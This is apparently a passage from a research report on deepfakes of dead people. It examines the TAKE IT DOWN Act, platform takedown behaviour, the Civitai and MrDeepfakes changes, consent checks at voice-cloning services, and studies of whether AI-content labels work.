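After the experiment, the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a crime to publish certain intimate images without consent, including realistic AI forgeries. It also gave platforms a year, until 19 May 2026, to set up a complaints process. Within 48 hours of receiving a valid request, a platform must remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies".

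The Act applies mainly to services whose primary purpose is to let users share material. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces it and can seek $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC (2026).

The Act counts an image as intimate only if it shows sexual conduct, certain bodily fluids or specific uncovered parts of the body. It therefore doesn't cover a cloned voice, however obscene the words, or a picture of someone in a bikini. This excludes much of what people make. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied about 50,000 public conversations in which X's chatbot, Grok, produced an image. Around 1,500 of them, or 3%, contained a sexualised picture of a real person. Users asked for a sexualised outfit in 54% of these and for less clothing or more nudity in 42%, with some requests counted as both.

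### Whether the Act covers the dead

The Act does not mention dead people. It defines an "identifiable individual" as someone who appears in an intimate image and can be recognised, which could include a person who has died. But a complaint must be signed by that individual or "an authorized person acting on behalf of such individual", and must state that the individual believes in good faith that the image is not consensual. After death, a person cannot hold that belief or authorise anyone to complain.

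Her executor could argue that the law has authorised him to act for her, but an earlier federal law weakens this argument. Since October 2022, the U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images* has let people sue someone who shares their intimate images without consent. It expressly lets an estate's representative or a family member take over the claim of a person who has died. The TAKE IT DOWN Act takes its definition of an intimate image from that law but omits the provision on people who have died. A platform could reasonably conclude that Congress did not intend to give relatives the 48-hour right.

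The family could still ask the platform to remove the image. The Act protects a platform that removes an image in good faith when the facts make unlawful publication apparent, even if the image turns out to be lawful, so a cautious platform has little reason to refuse. But if it does refuse, the family may not be able to show that it broke the Act.

The older law lets families sue the person who shared the image and seek $150,000 in fixed damages instead of proving their losses. It does not clearly cover AI forgeries. A bill passed by the U.S. Senate would add them, but families would still have to identify the person responsible first.

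### The first months of enforcement

Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) reports that the FTC wrote to at least 15 leading companies on 11 May to remind them of the deadline. According to the FTC (2026), the agency opened a website for complaints when the rule took effect. The next day, according to the FTC, it sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked.

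In September the FTC was still inviting complaints through *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). As of early December, it does not appear to have brought a case against a platform or published how many complaints it has received.

Prosecutors have moved faster against individuals. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that James Strahler received 15 years for crimes that included real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence. The Act's maximum is two years for publishing an image of an adult and three for an image of a child, so his sentence must reflect several offences. The case doesn't show how quickly platforms remove content.

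The closest thing to a compliance test covered only reporting forms. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, checked 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the deadline and found a way to report sexual deepfakes on all except Apple's App Store. Some forms were hard to find or required an account. Discord's reporting option referred to manipulated images "depicting you", so a bereaved relative could not truthfully select it. Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) reports that advocates still could not see how platforms were deciding what to remove.

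Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 experiment since the rule took effect. Fontana and colleagues collected their Grok conversations in February and March 2026, too early to measure the new duty, and did not report any images to X. They could not retrieve the images from 1,436 conversations, probably because users or X had deleted some of them. By a rough calculation, even if every missing image was a sexualised one that X had removed, about half of the sexualised images would still have been online when the researchers looked. X may have removed far fewer than half.

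A new experiment could repeat the old one almost exactly, adding a third group of reports filed under the Act. To test whether the Act helps when the person depicted has died, researchers would need a fourth group, in which the complainant says she is the dead woman's sister. If X removed the content reported in the third group but ignored the reports in the fourth, families would know that the Act was not working for them.

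### Lawful material that comes down too

A system that removed everything anyone complained about would score perfectly on speed and share removed. The 2024 experiment came close to showing this. X took down 25 pictures in response to copyright claims from invented women with randomly generated addresses. The claims were probably also invalid because American law generally gives no copyright to an image made entirely by AI. The researchers had good reasons for making them, but someone who wanted to suppress an unflattering documentary about their grandfather could send a similar notice.

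Larger studies of copyright notices suggest that bad claims are common. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield examined a sample of requests sent mostly to Google's web search. In about 4%, the material did not match the work the sender claimed to own. Nearly 30% were questionable, for example because the use might have been lawful or the notice left out required information. Some of these requests may still have been valid, so the share that affected lawful material was probably lower.

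Automated notices can also be useless without being harmful. Van der Sar found in *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows* that most of the addresses reported in November 2026 by the month's largest sender, Pornhub's parent company, were not in Google's search index, so Google had no results to remove. Counting these requests would make Google look unresponsive, but leaving them out would hide how carelessly some senders work.

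The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms stronger reasons to remove lawful material than copyright law does. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) pointed out that the act has no procedure for uploaders to object and get their material restored. It also sets no penalty for false requests. The NO FAKES bill would include both an objection procedure and a penalty. Another law firm, Latham & Watkins, advised platforms to "err on the side of removing" reported deepfakes unless they are clearly lawful. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher quoted by Indicator, called the likely result "shoot first, ask questions never". She worries most about false complaints against trans people, sex workers and political speech.

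These are sensible predictions, but no figures on wrongful removals under the Act seem to exist yet. Techdirt (2026) noted that civil society groups had warned Congress that the rules were open to abuse. The risk seems smaller for nude images than for replicas in general, because biographers and satirists rarely need realistic nude images of their subjects. If Congress gave heirs the same power over every voice clone, hosts would have 48 hours to judge whether a clone was being used for parody or historical work.

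### Copies and altered copies

Before their main experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether reporting one copy of a picture would lead X to remove another. It did not, even when the same account had posted both. Anyone who complains therefore has to find and report each copy separately, at least on a platform that works as X did in 2024. This result does not depend on whether the person pictured is alive.

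Content matching can help with this, and some social media platforms use StopNCII, a matching service for intimate images. Meta told Indicator that it uses fingerprints to remove identical copies of known images and stop new ones. But Li and colleagues warn that people can get past these filters by editing a picture and uploading it again. Neither they nor Meta compare re-upload rates with and without matching, so it is unclear how much difference matching makes in practice.

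The Act's duty covers only "known identical copies", which is less than matching can find. A cropped version is arguably a different picture, and a second generated picture of the same dead woman certainly is. Orrick also says it is unclear what counts as a reasonable effort to find identical copies.

### Most of the views come first

The audit cannot show how many views a fast removal prevents, because hardly anyone saw the posts. Li and colleagues cite research suggesting that attention to online material peaks within about 30 hours.

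Suppose a fake video of a dead singer would get 100,000 views if it stayed online, with 50,000 in the first 12 hours, 25,000 in the next 12, and so on, halving each time. The table shows how many views it would get before removal, depending on when her family complains and how quickly the host acts.

| Host removes the video | Family complains 12 hours after upload | Family complains 24 hours after upload |
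|---|---|---|
| 1 hour after the complaint | 52,800 | 76,400 |
| 20 hours after the complaint | 84,300 | 92,100 |
| 48 hours after the complaint | 96,900 | 98,400 |

If the family complained after a day and the host then took just 20 hours to remove the clip, about as long as X took over the copyright notices, 92% of the views would already have happened. A host that took the full 48 hours allowed by the TAKE IT DOWN Act would prevent fewer than 2% of them. If someone also posted a trimmed copy that drew 30,000 views before anyone noticed, the total audience would be larger than the original would have had alone, even if the host removed the original within an hour.

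Removal is still worthwhile because some videos attract viewers slowly for years, and a family may care less about the total number of views than about whether a grandchild can find the video later. But when a video spreads quickly, complaining 12 hours sooner can matter more than getting a faster response from the host. In this example, if the host took one hour to respond, the earlier complaint would prevent 23,600 views.

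Fakes of dead people are harder to discover early. A living person may search for their own name or hear about a fake from friends who recognise them. Drew Crecente learned from a phone alert that a chatbot was impersonating his dead daughter, but many dead people have nobody who would set up an alert. Hosts could look for fakes themselves, though families can't ordinarily use YouTube's likeness detection.

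## What happened when tools were restricted, sites closed and content labelled

A family can complain about a fake only after it is online. Companies can restrict the tools before a fake is made, and they can close a site or label its contents without waiting for a complaint. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing AI image models, banned models of real people, and MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, shut down. Within months, journalists had found thousands of the banned models on another site, and sexual deepfakes had increased on other forums. None of the research on these events includes separate figures for dead people.

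### Consent checks at six voice-cloning companies

In March 2025 the American organisation Consumer Reports published a test of six companies that offer voice cloning free or at low cost. Justin Brookman, its head of technology policy, described the method to a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Justin Brookman* (2025). Researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice with each company's product, using publicly available audio.

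Consumer Reports tested six voice cloning companies and easily made a clone with four of them. Those four, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, only asked customers to tick a box or make a similar statement that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI required the customer to speak a specific phrase first. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concluded that the four had failed to take basic steps to prevent misuse, and that products with so few safeguards might break existing consumer protection law.

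The test shows which safeguards existed at the time, but not how well they worked. Consumer Reports did not measure how many people cloned voices without permission, or whether the number fell when a company introduced a spoken check. Someone Descript turned away could have tried one of the other four companies. The colleague was not a celebrity, so the test could not show whether any company would have recognised and blocked a famous voice.

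Nobody seems to have repeated the test. In a July complaint to the FTC and state attorneys general, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) alleged that Speechify, one of the six companies, still relies on "little more than a self-attestation checkbox". If the allegation is right, the bad publicity changed little at Speechify.

Some companies have strict checks for their best voice clones and loose ones for the rest. *Alania-2* (2026), a technical report on a Turkish voice-cloning service, explains that customers who want a professional clone must read a text live so the software can compare their voice with the recordings. For an instant clone, they only have to state that the speaker consents, and the developers acknowledge that there is no other safeguard against misuse.

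A tick-box gives the dead almost no protection, because anyone can find recordings of a dead singer and tick the box. A live check should stop strangers from cloning the singer, but it also blocks relatives who have permission, as does ElevenLabs' rule for its most realistic clones. To let relatives through, a company would have to check their authority instead. 3DExport's *Real Person Likeness, Deepfake, and AI-Generated Content Policy*, the rules of a small marketplace for 3D models, requires authorisation from a dead person's estate, but only "where required by applicable law". English law gives estates no right to require this authorisation, so the rule might require nothing there.

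Consumer Reports also recommended adding a watermark to the audio, blocking clones of well-known people, and collecting customers' card details so that investigators can trace a fake. These measures don't depend on the speaker being alive, though blocking famous voices would help Elvis Presley's heirs more than the family of the dead teacher in the earlier examples.

### Models of real people on Civitai

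Many models on Civitai are small add-on files that let a general image generator depict a specific person. People can run them on their own computers, where no company checks what they make.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai at the end of 2024. People had downloaded them about 14.9 million times in just over two years. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) found that about 15% of the site's 221,304 add-on files, or roughly 33,000, imitated particular people, which supports the first count.

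At that time Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people on its site, but it did not clearly require their consent for models of them. People could ask it to remove models of themselves, but this opt-out did not stop the growth, and users uploaded almost 2,400 more in December 2024 alone. Civitai seems to have enforced its ban on realistic depictions of children much better, because Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce such images.

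Pressure from payment companies then forced Civitai to change its policy. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the site had lost its credit card processor and would pause card payments on 23 May 2025. That week, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of all models and pictures based on real people, sexual or not. Civitai said it had to do this to continue talks with new payment partners, and also mentioned the TAKE IT DOWN Act. 404 Media expected in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* that the ban would significantly hamper the making of sexual deepfakes, "at least temporarily".

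Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models. This was more than either 2024 count, probably in part because people had kept uploading models. By July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* had found over 5,000 of these models on Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing AI software.

404 Media counted only the copies it could find on one site, and everyone who had already downloaded a model still had it, so the count does not show that only a tenth of the models survived. The figure of 5,000 is also not directly comparable with the nearly 200 such models that Hawkins and colleagues found on Hugging Face in December 2024, because their search covered only certain types of model and left out the least popular ones.

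The ban clearly made these models harder to find on Civitai, but nobody seems to have measured whether people made fewer pictures of real people as a result. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) found that in early 2026 users of the anonymous forum 4chan were still sharing thousands of models for making sexual images. Those that depicted particular people mostly showed female celebrities. In July 2026, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, the non-profit AI Forensics found that Hugging Face was still hosting tools that could make sexual deepfakes.

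Payment companies had power over Civitai because it needed their services, but they had much less power over the people who made the models. Uploaders had received tips worth only about $1,500 in total for the "Celebrity" models, so most presumably weren't making them for the money.

Civitai's rule protects the dead better than most of the rules described so far. It covers any real person, famous or not, and applies even if no relative is left to complain. But it also stops families and museums from sharing a model of a dead person there. Civitai said it was helping to develop ways of verifying consent that might let it bring such models back. If it does, it will have to decide who can consent for someone who has died.

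### The end of MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes closed on 5 May 2025, saying that an essential service provider had permanently withdrawn its service. The US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act a week earlier, but nobody has confirmed that the vote led to the closure.

Closing a site ends viewing there and may prevent some casual viewing by people who would not look for another site. But the site's loss of traffic does not prove that people watch fewer deepfakes overall. To find that out, researchers would also have to measure viewing elsewhere, including in private groups.

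In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) counted weekly posts on 4chan and two other forums, which they call Website A and Website B. The counts run from November 2024 to September 2025 and cover the sections most likely to contain sexual deepfakes. To estimate what would have happened anyway, they took a weighted average of each forum's other pornographic sections that had followed a similar trend to the deepfake section before the House vote. The table shows how far each deepfake section then departed from that average.

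| Forum and section | What the researchers counted | Average weekly difference |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Posts | +737 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 (not significant) |
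| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 (not significant) |

To check whether chance could explain the increases, the researchers ran the same calculation on each forum's other sections, as if those had been affected. In the first five rows of the table, the deepfake section stood out more than any other. The 4chan result is the weakest because they had only nine other sections to compare it with.

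The comparison group makes this study much stronger than a before-and-after count, but the study still cannot separate the effect of the closure from that of the House vote a week earlier. On Website A, the increase began in mid-March, before both events and around the time of a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. 4chan was also offline for part of April.

AI image and video tools were also improving quickly in 2025, so AI material might have increased anyway. The comparison sections would not have shown this because they contained mostly other kinds of pornography. Former MrDeepfakes contributors alone probably can't explain the increase on Website A. Over the 23 weeks after the House vote, the site gained roughly 2,600 more newly active contributors than expected, but an earlier study had counted only 1,880 people who had ever posted media on MrDeepfakes. Some of the 2,600 may have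 watched videos on MrDeepfakes without posting there, and the method can count a person twice if they stop posting for two months.

Much of the material on 4chan also differed from that on MrDeepfakes, which allowed only fakes of celebrities. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's adult requests board, and 86% asked for sexual fakes. Most seemed to concern private people, such as girlfriends and classmates. Cui and colleagues found that 56% of the sexual fakes they collected on the same board showed people who were not celebrities, compared with under 5% in earlier studies. They describe this as a shift in who is targeted. Part of the difference must come from the choice of site, because earlier research had focused on sites that excluded private people.

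The study by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro is therefore good evidence that posting did not decline on these three forums, but weaker evidence that people moved there because of the closure. It also counted posts, not views. The researchers think the audience grew too, because requests increased, but a video on a less well-known forum might reach fewer people than it would have on MrDeepfakes.

Closing a site removes all its fakes, including those of dead people, without families having to complain. But the fakes in the earlier examples mostly appeared on Facebook, Spotify, YouTube and similar services, which nobody is going to close for this reason. Nobody seems to have studied whether users moved to other generators to make clips of dead celebrities after Sora shut down in April 2026.

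### How often platforms label AI content

Indicator has twice tested whether platforms label AI-generated pictures and videos. In the first audit, in October 2025, it published 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about a third. Pinterest did best, correctly labelling 55% of the posts on its platform.

In March 2026 Indicator repeated its test, posting more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what it posted there, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

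A platform can label a picture most easily if the generator's maker attaches a machine-readable mark and the platform checks for it. According to the standards body IPTC, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models in the March audit. But LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some Meta AI images that Meta's own Instagram recognised.

Indicator made all the material itself, so it knew exactly what the platforms should have labelled. But it used tools from large companies that have promised to support labelling, so platforms may do worse with other material. Both audits took place before August 2026, when the EU's disclosure duties were due to begin. Neither covered songs, which Deezer labels by analysing the sound.

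AI Forensics examined AI images that appeared in search results instead of posting its own. About half of those on TikTok had a label, compared with 23% on Instagram, but the Instagram figure is weak evidence because it comes from only 13 posts. Sampling search results shows what users see, but it can miss fakes the researchers don't recognise.

These results probably apply fairly well to fakes of dead people, because whether a platform detects a mark in a file doesn't depend on whether the person pictured is alive.

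### Whether labels change what people believe

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments on people who knew in advance that a video was fake. In one, Americans watched a fictional official, John Carter, apparently admit to taking a bribe. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words. Participants then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

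| What participants saw | Average rating of guilt |
|---|---|
| Video with the incriminating words covered | −0.29 |
| Deepfake without a warning | 2.14 |
| Deepfake after a general warning that deepfakes exist | 0.73 |
| Deepfake after a warning that this video was a deepfake | 0.62 |

The specific warning removed about 60% of the deepfake's effect. Across the three experiments, most participants still relied on what a deepfake showed after such a warning, including some who believed the warning.

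The groups in the table had only 34 to 48 people each, and the situation was artificial. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that, because Carter was fictional, participants may have treated the video as a clue in a story and not as evidence about a real man. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, a different team used a deepfake in which a witness accused someone else of a crime. Giving people further reasons to distrust the witness did not make the warning work better.

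Labels seem to affect people's beliefs more than their behaviour. In an experiment with written policy news, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that an AI label made the text seem less accurate and reduced interest in the policy, but had no significant effect on support for it. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews research in which labels reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels saying only that AI had made a post did little to change whether people intended to engage with it. Warnings that a post might be misleading were better suited to discouraging sharing.

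Labels can also have side effects. *Unspectacular Feed* describes a study in which people relied on them too much. Participants became more willing to believe false claims shown with unlabelled, human-made pictures, and more sceptical of true claims shown with labelled AI pictures. If people treat a missing label as a sign that something is genuine, the many fakes that platforms fail to label could become more convincing.

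None of these experiments used an imitation of someone participants knew to be dead. A label would probably matter most for a fake that could pass for an old recording, such as a fabricated interview with Elvis Presley, supposedly from 1970. If he confessed to something in the interview, the experiments suggest that people might still be somewhat suspicious of him despite the label, and he could not deny it himself.

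### Why heirs may object to a labelled replica

Even if platforms labelled every replica and every viewer believed the labels, a soap company could use a dead man's voice in an advertisement without asking his daughter. The company would profit from his voice, and she would still have to hear it. If he had left instructions against advertising, the company would be ignoring them. Under Denmark's draft law, the label might even defeat her claim.

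Much of the public would probably share that last objection. Participants in Iwasaki's experiment knew the replica would be artificial, but almost none accepted it if the dead woman had refused. They were not worried about being fooled, so labelling the replica would not have resolved their objection.
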